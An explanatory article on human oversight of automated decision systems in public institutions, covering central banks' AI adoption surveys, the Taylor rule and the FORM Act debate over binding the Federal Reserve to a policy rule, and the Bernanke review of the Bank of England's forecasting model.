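# Human oversight of automated decision systems in central banks and other public institutions

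## What it means to oversee an automated public decision

An automated decision system is a formula, a statistical model or an AI system whose output makes a decision or feeds directly into one. Public institutions have used such systems for decades. Tax offices use them to select returns for audit, welfare agencies to calculate payments, and central banks to forecast inflation before setting interest rates. Human oversight is whatever people do to check a system's output and to stop or correct the system when it is wrong. It ranges from an economist rebuilding an estimate by hand to an official clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day. The two can look the same on an organisation chart, which is a large part of why the subject is difficult.

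### What a central bank decides, and who asks it why

A central bank's best-known decision is where to set short-term interest rates. When it raises them, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices tend to rise more slowly. Cutting rates has the opposite effect. Much of the effect takes a year or more to appear, so the decision always depends on some kind of forecast. Central banks also invest their countries' reserves of foreign currency and gold, oversee payment systems and, in many countries, supervise commercial banks.

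Central bank committees set interest rates. The US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has twelve votes: seven for the governors in Washington, one for the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four that rotate among the other eleven regional presidents. The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) consists of the six members of its Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's 21 national central banks. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, four of them from outside the Bank. Each committee meets about eight times a year to decide on rates.

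The officials who vote on interest rates are not elected, and politicians may not ordinarily tell them how to vote. This legal protection of monetary policy decisions from political instruction is called central bank independence. The usual argument for it is that a government close to an election has a motive to want cheap credit now and leave the inflation to its successor. The drawback is that voters who dislike a rate decision cannot remove the people who made it. Legislators get an explanation instead. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year, the president of the ECB appears before a committee of the European Parliament every quarter, and the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation strays more than one percentage point from its 2 per cent target. The general name for the duty to explain a decision to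 an outside body and face consequences is accountability for reasons.

Automation strains this arrangement. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who answers for the judgements that follow once AI shapes the information behind monetary policy. Suppose a governor tells a parliamentary committee that rates went up because the bank expects inflation of 3 per cent, and a member asks why 3 per cent. If the answer lies in a model whose workings nobody at the bank can retrace, the governor cannot explain the forecast, and the legislators have no power to instruct the bank instead. Human judgement is opaque too, and nine people may vote for the same rate rise for nine different reasons, but a legislator can cross-examine each of them.

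### From a fixed formula to an AI agent

The simplest automated decision system in monetary policy is a policy rule, a formula that calculates an interest rate from economic data such as inflation and output. For example, a hypothetical rule that uses only inflation might be rate = 4 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2). If inflation is 3 per cent, the rule gives a rate of 5.5 per cent. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand and, if they disagree with the result, point to the number in the formula that produced it.

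A rule can be easy to read and still work poorly. Banks watch for money laundering mostly with fixed rules of this kind, such as one that raises an alert when a cash deposit passes a threshold. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, notes that often 95 per cent or more of these alerts are false. Criminals can also stay under the threshold by splitting their transfers.

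A conventional forecasting model is more complex than a policy rule, but economists wrote its many equations and can say what each one stands for. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. According to BIS, the program adjusts its internal parameters during training until they fit past outcomes, with the aim of predicting well on data it has not seen and less emphasis on how it reaches the prediction. A person can check a policy rule by reading it, but the main way to check a machine-learning model is to test it, which requires fresh data and some idea of where the model is likely to fail. Large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language, are even harder to test this way because they might produce such a wide range of outputs.

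AI agents, which carry out a chain of tasks themselves, are at the far end of this range. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, outlines how a central bank's statisticians might use them. One agent looks for errors in incoming data, another estimates the missing values, and a third checks those estimates, supporting human validation "as needed". The paper also calls for rigorous human oversight and systematic testing of such systems. Both are needed in this example because one agent checks another's work and a person may see only what the last agent passes on.

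A system's complexity is separate from its authority, though people easily confuse the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In a central bank, the prediction might be 3 per cent inflation, the recommendation a quarter-point rise, the decision a committee vote, and the execution a set of money market operations. A system can take over any of these steps. Where people use its output as advice and a person formally decides, it provides decision support. Where the output takes effect without anyone's decision, the institution has delegated fully. A one-line formula with the force of law would be full delegation, while an advanced language model may only summarise the news.

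### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms describe the person's role in overseeing an automated decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In online banking, for example, the app fills in the payee and the amount, but no money moves until the customer presses "confirm". With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. A driver using cruise control is on the loop, because the car holds its speed by itself while the driver watches the road and brakes when necessary.

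Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A payment waits until the bank customer approves it, while a car that is driving itself keeps going even if the driver stops paying attention. Monitoring therefore suits decisions that come too fast for individual approval and that someone can reverse. For example, a bank can unblock a customer's card within minutes. An interest rate decision is much harder to reverse once markets have traded on it, and a central bank makes only about eight a year, so there is time to approve each one.

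Neither term describes how well the person checks. The customer can press "confirm" without reading the amount. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. Requiring a human signature does not by itself prevent this.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer is the person assigned to check a system's output and, if needed, reject it. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation.

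The National Bank of Ukraine offers a small example of human review. When Russia stepped up its strikes on warehouses one summer, the bank needed to estimate quickly how the damage would affect consumer prices. With an AI assistant, an analyst took a few days to compile a register of the strikes, estimate how strongly the goods and services in the consumer basket depend on logistics costs, and build a model. The bank's governor, Andriy Pyshnyy, said he trusted the estimate because an analyst had made it, according to Capital.ua's *НБУ розширює використання штучного інтелекту в аналітичній роботі*. The analyst had understood that the bank needed the scale of the shock and the channels through which it would reach prices, more than an exact number. The analyst had also rechecked the sources and the model's parameters, because the assistant could make errors such as putting a bombed warehouse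 in the wrong region. Pyshnyy is not a neutral source on his own bank, but his account specifies what the analyst checked.

The analyst's case shows two of the things a reviewer needs. The first is to understand the subject well enough to form a view without the machine, and to know how the particular system tends to go wrong. The second is information to check the system's output against. The analyst could look up where a warehouse stood, but a caseworker who sees a risk score of 0.83 with no file behind it has no way to check the score.

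Time is the easiest condition for oversight to measure and probably the easiest to take away. A reviewer who must clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has, on average, less than two and a half minutes for each, including those that need several hours. Reviewers also need authority, which means that an override must change the outcome rather than just add a comment that nobody is obliged to read.

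The last condition is that reviewers face no penalty for using this authority. Institutions can undermine this without meaning to. A reviewer who overrides the system and gets a bad result takes all the blame, rather than the partial blame that comes with following a system that was wrong. An office that requires a written justification for every override, but none for agreement, also discourages disagreement by making it more work.

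Having plenty of one condition for oversight does not make up for lacking another. An expert with unlimited time but no power to reject a decision can only comment on it. A manager also cannot tell from the number of overrides whether oversight works, because a reviewer who almost never overrides the system may be working with an excellent one or may have stopped checking its decisions.

Oversight involves three separate questions. The first is who checks the system, which an institution can usually answer by naming a person or a team. The second is whether that person or team still has the skill to check it. They may keep the job title but lose the ability through skill loss, the decline of a person's or institution's ability to do or judge a task after a system takes it over. The third is who demands the reasons. This has to be someone outside the institution, such as a legislature, a court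 or a supreme audit institution (a country's independent national auditor of government). A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a central bank may have a conscientious validation team, and a governor who passes the team's explanations on to parliament in good faith, even though no one on the team has ever made a forecast without the model they validate.

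### How far central banks use AI

Survey estimates of the share of central banks that use AI range from less than one in five to nearly nine in ten. Most of the difference comes from who responded and how the surveys defined use.

The widest survey is by the Irving Fisher Committee (IFC), a forum for central bank statistics that the BIS hosts. It gathered responses from 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88 per cent of these jurisdictions used generative AI. The question was "Are you currently using generative AI in your institution?" (Naudon, 2026, *IFC survey on central banks’ use of AI and ML*), so an institution could answer yes if a single programmer used a coding assistant. Only a quarter of respondents had multiple applications in full production.

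The same survey gives some idea of who does the checking. According to Araujo and colleagues, individual business areas developed about two-thirds of AI projects, and 39 per cent of central banks had a central structure to govern them. About a third had a policy on the use of AI, but only 5 per cent of all central banks had published one.

The share of central banks that use no AI has shrunk over the past two years, and almost none remain, according to a BIS survey. The National Bank of Ukraine cited the survey in a statement, which Capital.ua relayed from another news outlet, Dilo. Central banks' expectations have changed less. In 2024 they expected AI to have the largest effects in cyber security, research and statistics, and milder ones in their core policy work. On 28 October 2026, the day the BIS published Cova (2026), *AI readiness in central banks*, CEO Magazyn Polska's *Banki centralne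 stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (2026) reported much the same order from the BIS, with cyber security at the top and monetary policy well behind.

The best detail on AI use closer to monetary policy comes from Asia and the Pacific. SEACEN, a research and training centre for the region's central banks, surveyed 33 institutions and received 19 responses. In its *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), 17 of the 19 said they actively use AI tools, while 18 reported uses in economic analysis, forecasting and policy analysis. The higher second figure suggests that "use" had a loose meaning. The survey counted pilot projects, and its definition of AI included rule-based expert systems. Nine institutions had AI tools in their monetary policy departments. Nine used them to forecast inflation, twelve to analyse text, and eight for "policy analysis and implementation",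 which could mean anything from summarising literature to drafting a recommendation.

The trade publication Central Banking surveys departments separately, and its results differ by department. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026) reports that most economics departments in its sample of 31 central banks now add machine learning or AI to their traditional models. In risk management, 39.6 per cent of 48 respondents use no AI, and the rest use it mostly for research, drafting and transcription, according to Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* (2026). Among 35 bank supervisors, about three-quarters use AI, most often to summarise documents. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) puts the previous year's share at 24.2 per cent. The increase is so steep that a change in who replied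 may explain some of it.

Nearly all of this use is in analysis. The committees still vote, so formally a person decides every interest rate. But members base their votes on what their staff prepare. If AI systems have estimated current growth, sorted the news and drafted the briefing, they have influenced the decision before the vote, and a member who sees only the finished briefing cannot easily check those earlier steps.

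The most telling figures on the use of AI in actual decisions concern the management of foreign reserves, where a central bank buys and sells assets much as a large investor does. OMFIF, a London think tank, found in its 2025 survey that 61 per cent of central banks saw no meaningful support from AI in their operations yet. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma*, which draws on talks with ten central banks, reports that they keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. OMFIF's *Investing amid shifting tides* (2026), which draws on a survey of 90 central banks, pension funds and sovereign funds, reports that 89 per cent of central banks in developed economies had some form of AI implementation, compared with 44 per cent in emerging markets.

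On a narrower question, Central Banking's *Trends in reserve management 2026* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with 17.5 per cent of 97 reserve managers using AI, up from 11.4 per cent a year earlier. Of the 17 central banks that said what they used it for, ten named staff efficiency and nine named reporting. None used it for tactical trading, although three had said they did in 2025. Four used it in strategic asset allocation, the long-term division of reserves among currencies and types of asset, up from none the year before. That is a very small number, and the answers do not show whether the AI proposed an allocation or only prepared material for the people who chose one.

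## The bills that would have tied the Federal Reserve to a formula

In 2015 and 2017, the US House of Representatives passed bills that would have made the Federal Reserve (the Fed) publish a policy rule and answer to Congress for it. The Senate passed neither. The bills grew out of a long argument among economists over whether central bankers should follow rules or use discretion.

### Rules versus discretion

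A monetary policy committee can use its discretion, reassessing the economy at each meeting and setting whatever interest rate it thinks best, or it can commit in advance to a rule for responding to events. The economic historian Michael Bordo traces the dispute over these two approaches back to early nineteenth-century Britain. Milton Friedman revived the case for rules in 1960. He blamed the Fed for failing to stop the banking panics of the Great Depression, and he wanted it to expand the money supply at a steady rate instead of trying to fine-tune the economy.

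Friedman (1984), in *Monetary Policy Structures*, told members of Congress that if the Fed had followed his advice and increased the money supply by 3 per cent every year, it would have been a modest accounting agency, and "you might as well replace it with a computer". The Richmond Fed, one of the twelve regional reserve banks, describes the computer's only task as printing the same amount of money month after month. The computer would have needed no intelligence, unlike the AI systems that some people now propose for setting interest rates. Friedman was also explaining why the Fed had ignored his advice. He argued that nobody would rank the head of an accounting agency as the second most important person in the country, so officials had every reason to persuade themselves that his rule was bad.

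Another argument for rules comes from the problem of time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977. Suppose a central bank promises low inflation, and firms and workers sign contracts that rely on that promise. The bank can then raise employment for a while by making credit cheap. Because firms and workers can foresee this, they build higher inflation into their contracts from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A bank that has credibly bound itself to a rule avoids this problem.

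The case for discretion is that no formula can cover every situation. After the stock market crash of October 1987, the Fed supplied extra reserves to the banks to keep credit flowing, whereas Friedman's computer would have continued to create the usual amount of money.

### The Taylor rule

The Stanford economist John Taylor proposed a rule that does respond to the economy. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, gave this formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight rate between banks that the Fed steers:

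rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain, and it is negative in a slump. The first 2 is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that suits an economy in balance. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. With inflation on target and no gap, the rule gives 4 per cent. With inflation at 3 per cent and a gap of +1 per cent, it gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6 per cent. Each extra point of inflation adds one and a half points to the rate, so borrowing becomes dearer even after inflation. (The inflation-only rule in the previous section is the Taylor rule with the gap set to zero.)

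If the weight on the gap is doubled from 0.5 to 1, the prescribed rate for the same economy rises by half a point to 6.5 per cent. That is twice the size of an ordinary rate change, and the difference grows with the gap. In a recession with inflation at 2 per cent and a gap of −4 per cent, Taylor's version gives 2 per cent and the doubled version gives zero. Taylor's paper does not settle which weight is right. He wrote that researchers agreed on the general form of a good rule but not on its coefficients, and that he had picked round numbers to make discussion easier.

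The formula became famous because it tracked what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992, apart from the easing after the 1987 crash. Taylor did not want the Fed to follow it mechanically. He wrote that operating a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer", and suggested that Fed staff add it to the briefing books that members of the FOMC, the Fed's rate-setting committee, read before they vote.

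Taylor's own example of that judgement is the oil shock of 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel at the end of July to a peak of $46 in mid-October. Following the rule literally meant raising interest rates, because the shock would raise prices more than it lowered output. But the futures price for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4, which meant traders expected the spike to pass. Taylor concluded that raising rates would have been a mistake.

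### What the bills required

The first of the two bills was the *Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015*, or FORM Act. Under section 2, the Fed's chair would have had to send a "Directive Policy Rule" within 48 hours of each FOMC meeting to one committee in each chamber of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the supreme audit institution of the United States. The chair would also have had to name the members who had voted for the rule.

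The FOMC could write the rule itself, but the bill specified its contents. The rule had to include an estimate of inflation, at least one measure of output or of the money supply, and the method of calculating each. It had to give the coefficients that produced the current interest rate and a range of future rates if the inputs changed. The FOMC also had to calculate expected inflation over five years "with mathematical precision", although inflation forecasts are uncertain.

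The bill also defined a "Reference Policy Rule", which is Taylor's 1993 formula written out in words. The FOMC would have had to state whether its own rule substantially conformed to this one and, if not, explain how far it departed and give a detailed justification.

The GAO would then have compared the new rule with the last one. If the rule had materially changed, the GAO would have had seven days from the meeting to report whether the rule and the FOMC complied with the section. After a finding of non-compliance, the head of either congressional committee could have called the Fed's chair to testify within seven legislative days. After those seven legislative days, a committee could have asked the GAO to audit the conduct of monetary policy and set the terms of the audit. A committee head could also have requested a hearing on a change that complied.

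The FOMC did not have to carry out its plans if it decided that it could not or should not do so "due to changing market conditions". It then had 48 hours to send an explanation and an updated rule, and the GAO had another 48 hours to judge whether the update complied.

The House passed the FORM Act on 19 November 2015. LegiScan's *US HB3189* (2015) lists 21 sponsors, all Republicans, and records that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee that December and died there. Two years later House Republicans put almost the same text into the Financial CHOICE Act (2017), a much larger bill to undo many bank regulations that followed the 2008 crisis. The House passed it by 233 votes to 186 on 8 June 2017. The Senate Banking Committee held hearings in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB10* (2017), and the bill got no further.

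### How far the bills would have bound the Fed

The two sides disagreed about whether the section would bind the Fed to a formula. Yellen (2015), then the Fed's chair, wrote to House leaders three days before the vote that the formula "would dictate" how the FOMC set policy at every meeting. Taylor and 23 other economists and former officials, three of them Nobel laureates, wrote in the *Statement on Policy Rules Legislation* (2016) that the section "does not chain the Fed to any rule".

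On this point the text that the House passed supports Taylor. The FOMC chose the rule, could change it at any meeting, and could set it aside when conditions changed. Yellen also told the House leaders that any change of rule would require the GAO to carry out a full review of monetary policy. In the passed text, a material change led to a short compliance report, and section 2 allowed an audit only after a finding of non-compliance and a committee's request. Yellen may have been working from earlier wording. *The Financial CHOICE Act in the 115th Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) describes the later bill more accurately, as requiring the Fed to "compare" its decisions to a mathematical rule.

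The same problem weakens Yellen's most striking evidence. From late 2008 the Fed's policy rate was close to zero and could hardly go lower, so the Fed bought bonds and gave guidance about future rates instead. Yellen wrote that no simple rule deals adequately with that limit. She cited a study in which Fed economists estimated that, had the Fed followed the reference rule and promised to keep following it, unemployment in late 2015 would still have been above 6 per cent, with inflation somewhat below zero. That is a good argument against obeying the Taylor rule, but a weaker one against the FORM Act, which would have let the Fed depart from the rule in 2008 if it explained why.

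The committee might not have been entirely free to make that choice. If it followed the Taylor rule, it only had to say so, but if it departed from the rule, it owed Congress a detailed justification. The extra work would have fallen on people who disagreed with the formula, as it does in an office that requires written reasons for overrides but not for agreement. Had the bills been law during the 1990 oil shock, the FOMC would have had to send Congress an explanation and a rewritten rule within two days in order to hold rates steady against its rule. Oil futures prices gave it a good explanation, but it would have been rewriting a long-term rule to fit a spike it expected to pass, and might then have faced a hearing.

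Yellen's main objection was political. She argued that since the late 1970s Congress had set the Fed's goals and left it to pursue them, and that the bill would have put Congress and the GAO in a position to influence rate decisions in real time. The bill's deadlines partly support her argument, because the FOMC meets about every six weeks, so a GAO report after seven days and a hearing soon afterwards could easily come before the next vote. The White House (2015), in its *Statement of Administration Policy*, also opposed the bill on grounds of independence.

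According to Yellen, section 13 of the bill would have let the GAO review monetary policy decisions at any time, making the conditions in section 2 almost redundant. Taylor and the other signatories endorsed only section 2, so some of the dispute was between supporters of one section and critics of another.

The signatories also responded to the objection about independence. They wrote that a central bank that has published its strategy can more easily resist a government that wants low interest rates. This argument has some merit, because a compliant chair who wanted a rate of 4 per cent when the Fed's own rule gave 6 would have to explain the difference in public. But the committee head who called the hearing might also want 4 per cent, and the bill gave committee heads the same powers whatever rate they wanted. Whether the procedure protected the Fed from political pressure or exposed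 it to more would have depended on who ran the committees.

The signatories' central claim, that monetary policy works best when it follows a clear rule, is hard to test. The obvious test is to compare periods when the Fed stayed close to a rule with periods when it did not. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland (2019) acknowledge that economists disagree about how to classify the periods, and that defenders of discretion can reply that unusual dangers called for the departures. Taylor (2017), in *Rules Versus Discretion*, also concedes that the two are hard to distinguish in practice. Yellen noted that even in the calm 1980s and 1990s the actual rate often diverged from the reference rule and was above it much of the time. Those decades are among the best in the Fed's record, so either the Fed was following some other rule or its success did not depend on following Taylor's formula closely.

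### Where the discretion goes

Rep. Huizenga's office (2015), summarizing the FORM Act, which he sponsored in the House, describes a policy rule as an equation that "shows exactly why" the Fed recommends a course. But an equation shows only how the inputs combine to produce the rate, not why the weight on the gap is 0.5 or why anyone believes the gap is +1.

In the earlier example, inflation is 3 per cent, the gap is +1 per cent and the rule gives a rate of 6 per cent. If the FOMC preferred 5.5 per cent, it could cut the weight on the gap from 0.5 to zero. Under the FORM Act, Congress would have seen this immediately, because the coefficients would have been part of the published rule and the GAO would have checked them for changes. The FOMC could also reach 5.5 per cent without changing the rule, by lowering its estimate of the gap from +1 per cent to zero. The bill required the FOMC to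 disclose how it calculated its inputs, so a new method might have attracted attention, but a new judgement within the old method probably would not have.

Nobody can observe the gap directly. Taylor notes in his paper that estimating what the economy can sustain involves predictions about productivity, the size of the workforce and the natural rate of unemployment, which is roughly the lowest rate that does not push inflation up. According to the Richmond Fed, policymakers in the 1970s took the natural rate to be 4 per cent when it had risen well above that, so they thought the economy was slack and kept monetary policy too loose. If, for example, inflation is 5 per cent and the staff put the gap at −3 per cent when it is really +1 per cent, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 7 per cent instead of 9.

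The economist Athanasios Orphanides went further. According to the Richmond Fed, he found that Taylor's formula also fits the Fed's policy during the great inflation of the 1970s when it is calculated from the data policymakers had at the time. If he is right, a GAO official checking the Fed against the Taylor rule in 1975 might well have found nothing to report, even though inflation was out of control. Orphanides nevertheless signed the statement in favour of the FORM Act. His remedy for bad estimates is a simpler rule that needs fewer of them, and the bill allowed such a rule, based on inflation and the money supply without the output gap. But the FOMC would still have had to justify any departure from a reference rule that includes the gap.

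Taylor and the other signatories cite as a precedent the years from 1977 to 2000, when the law required the Fed to set and report ranges for the growth of the money supply. Friedman, who wanted more congressional control, had watched the beginning of that experiment and thought the Fed had gutted it. Congress first asked for yearly targets in 1975, and he told the members that the Fed had used two tricks to evade them. The first was "base drift". If the money supply started at 100 with a growth target of 5 per cent, and reached 110 instead of 105, the Fed applied the next year's 5 per cent to the 110, so the overshoot no longer counted. The second was to have several definitions of money, so that it could switch between them. The FORM Act's drafters had learned from some of this, since they required the exact coefficients and a justification for changes, but they could not ensure by law that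 the estimate of the gap would be correct.

A published formula does make it easier for legislators to demand some of the Fed's reasons. A legislator who asks why the rate is 6 per cent may get a general account of the economic outlook if there is no formula to refer to. A formula lets the legislator ask why the Fed thinks the economy is running 1 per cent above what it can sustain, which is a narrower question and harder to dodge. But the Fed's discretion then lies in that estimate, which fewer people can follow, and it takes an economist with the data to tell a good answer from a convenient one. The compliance check in section 2 did not require the GAO to make that judgement.

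### What the GAO may not audit

The GAO could not do that work on its own initiative either. Section 714 of title 31 of the US Code bars it from auditing the Fed's deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy, as well as transactions that the FOMC directs. The Fed is still audited in other ways, as Yellen stressed. An outside accounting firm audits its financial statements every year, the GAO can examine its lending, and the Fed publishes its balance sheet every week. These audits and disclosures show what the Fed owns and whom it has lent to, but they don't examine why it set a particular interest rate.

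Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to remove the bar. Senator Rand Paul and six colleagues introduced the latest Senate bill, *S. 2327* (2025), in July 2025. It would require a full GAO audit of the Fed within a year. It would also open monetary policy deliberations to the GAO from then on, according to *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (The Lobby News, 2025). In *Sens. Rick Scott, Rand Paul Lead Effort to Audit the Fed*, Sen. Rick Scott's office (2025) justified the bill by citing the Fed's failure to control inflation, its expanded balance sheet and its lack of accountability. An audit of deliberations could reveal something new only about the third complaint, because inflation and the balance sheet are already public knowledge.

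The last recorded action on the Senate's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* was in committee on 11 December 2025 (Congress Docket, 2025). Representative Thomas Massie's House version has been in committee since 3 January 2025 (WTFVote, 2025). By mid-2026 neither bill had reached a floor vote, and both expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Fed now does part of what the FORM Act would have required, though no law obliges it to. Since 2017 its semiannual report to Congress has often compared the actual interest rate with the rates that several policy rules would give, including Taylor's and a version that doubles the weight on the gap. The Fed chooses the rules, writes the commentary, and can leave the comparison out.

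Recent changes under Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in 2026, show how much of its reporting is voluntary. *All eyes on Kevin Warsh as Fed chair testifies before Congress* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that at the June 2026 meeting Warsh withheld his own forecast from the "dot plot", the chart of where each policymaker expects interest rates to go, and shortened the Fed's guidance about future policy. The FORM Act would have required a range of future rates after every meeting. Warsh has also set up five task forces, including one on communications and one on inflation frameworks. He told the House in July that they would report first to the FOMC's 19 policymakers and that he would then present the findings to the public himself, according to *Takeaways from Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh’s first congressional testimony* (Mena, 2026).

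## The Bank of England's forecasting model and its neglected upkeep

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee explains its interest rate decisions mainly through a forecast rather than a formula. After 2021 the forecasts went badly wrong, and the Bank asked an outsider to review how it produced them. He found that the staff relied every quarter on software and models that they had too little time to maintain.

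### How the staff and the committee made a forecast

The Bank's central model, introduced in 2011, is COMPASS (Central Organising Model for Projection Analysis and Scenario Simulation), a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Its equations describe how households and firms make choices over time in the face of random shocks, and a computer solves them together so that the choices are consistent with one another. The model is small, with 18 data series and 175 parameters, which set how strongly one variable responds to another. In *TRUSTED AI*, James Benford (2024), the Bank's chief data officer, compared the 175 parameters with the 405 billion in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 language model. About 50 supporting models covered what COMPASS left out, such as the details of banking and energy.

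Each forecast took five or six weeks to produce. The staff started from the previous quarter's forecast and updated it with new data. MPC members joined in the second or third week, and over a series of meetings they questioned the draft and added their own judgements. For example, members came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages more, and for longer, than the models predicted, so they raised the forecasts for both inflation and wages. The committee then approved the result as its "best collective judgement". It did not vote on the forecast, and a member who disagreed had no formal way to dissent.

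The forecast was also conditional on interest rates following the path that financial markets implied and on government policy staying as ministers had last announced it. In February 2021 the Bank therefore forecast unemployment as if the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would lapse. Ministers soon renewed the scheme, as most people had expected, so unemployment came in lower than the forecast.

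The Bank had come to depend on a forecasting system that it did not maintain, even though the MPC had delegated no decisions to it. Committee members edited the forecast line by line with the staff and then voted on rates separately, which is far more human involvement than most automated decision systems get. The system was not AI either, and the Bank's own AI strategy excludes traditional econometric models by definition.

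### What Bernanke found

The Bank's governing board, the Court of Directors, commissioned a review in May 2023, after UK inflation had passed 10 per cent. It chose Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to lead the review and asked for lessons for the future rather than a judgement on past rate decisions. That November, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee said the Bank had relied too much on "inadequate forecasting models", according to The Herald.

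For *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) drew on about 60 interviews, a staff survey and three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 decision. With special permission, he also observed the meetings where the MPC made that decision.

The most serious problems he found were in the tools. The Bank's commercial database held several million data series, but the software for accessing them was so old that staff could need extra programs and several more steps to find one series or draw a chart. They often had to move one model's results into the next by hand. They did not regularly re-estimate many of the models on new data or test them against unusual conditions. Years of makeshift fixes had left the system too unwieldy for staff to answer many of the questions the MPC might ask.

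COMPASS was still officially the benchmark, but staff had switched to a supporting model to predict how a change in interest rates would affect the economy, which is one of the main things a central bank needs a model for. By then, perhaps the most important use of COMPASS was to add up other models' results and people's judgements and keep the accounting consistent.

The system went unrepaired because staff lacked time, not because they had lost their skill. They spent the hours needed for repairs on meeting each quarterly deadline, and the unrepaired system then made the next forecast slower to produce. Bernanke did not blame the staff, and MPC members uniformly praised their competence.

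The Bank's incentives made the neglect worse. Survey respondents had been in their roles for about three years on average, and most of those who had been promoted had got their promotion by applying for another post. An economist who had learned a model's quirks therefore had a good reason to change jobs. Staff with doctorates were the best equipped to rebuild the models, but only 45 per cent of them said they spent substantial or moderate time on the forecast, compared with 73 per cent of the others. Many of those with doctorates thought journal articles did more for their careers.

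David Stockton, who reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2012, had already criticised its habit of making only small changes from one forecast to the next and had raised similar points about staffing.

### Whether poor upkeep caused the errors

Bernanke's comparison with other central banks mostly rules out the neglected model as the cause of the Bank's bad forecasts during the inflation surge. He used the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. For example, two misses of 1 and 7 percentage points give a score of 5, although their plain average is 4.

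| Inflation forecasts one year ahead | Error, 2015–19 | Error, mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sveriges Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

The Bank ranked in the middle, but the ranking of countries should carry little weight because they faced different shocks. UK gas prices rose by 520 per cent between the start of 2021 and August 2022, and higher gas prices hurt Britain and the euro area more than the United States. The last row is the fairest test because outside forecasters were predicting the same inflation rate without the Bank's old software. They did slightly worse, and their errors closely tracked the Bank's, with a correlation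 of 0.97.

This doesn't show that the Bank's methods were sound, since everyone could have shared the same weakness, as Bernanke acknowledged. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that slow reactions mattered as well as shocks. When several forecasts in a row miss in the same direction by growing amounts, a forecaster can use the misses to estimate the new trend. They made this argument with hindsight, but the signal they describe was available at the time.

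The Bank's own later analysis attributed much of the peak error, in late 2022, to energy prices and other global factors that nobody had foreseen. But the Bank also found that its inflation and wage forecasts had been "repeatedly too low", according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*. Since mid-2021 wage growth had averaged almost three percentage points more than predicted, and the Bank called its understanding of the labour market a "relative weak spot". Gas prices alone do not easily explain why the wage forecasts were too low for so long.

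### How the patches hid the faults

The clearer effect of poor upkeep was that the Bank found it harder to learn from its errors and explain its forecasts. Suppose a model predicts inflation of 2 per cent in two years' time. The committee thinks this is too low, so it adds 0.4 points for wages, then another 0.3 the next quarter, and publishes 2.7 per cent. Inflation turns out to be 2.8 per cent. The published forecast missed by only 0.1 points but the model missed by 0.8, and anyone who checks only the published figure will see no reason to fix the model.

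Suppose the next forecast is 2.4 per cent. Energy prices may have fallen, a member may have changed their mind about wages, or someone may have copied a number wrongly between two models. To find out why the forecast changed, the staff have to rerun the old one and change one thing at a time, and the Bank's system made this slow and awkward.

Bernanke feared that something like this was happening. Each forecast started from the last one, and the judgements accumulated. COMPASS in particular tended to show inflation returning to 2 per cent too quickly. In the model, people's long-run expectations of inflation stay at the target, so inflation always returns there eventually. A committee that keeps correcting this tendency by hand may get better forecasts for a while, but it also removes the evidence that the model needs repair.

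The Bank did have some safeguards. Staff kept records of judgements, and about once a year the Bank published an analysis of its forecast errors. Interviewees also recalled that staff had once held "forecast challenge" meetings to air alternative views. Bernanke wanted the Bank to do this kind of work routinely and to quantify how much each judgement and model had contributed to an error.

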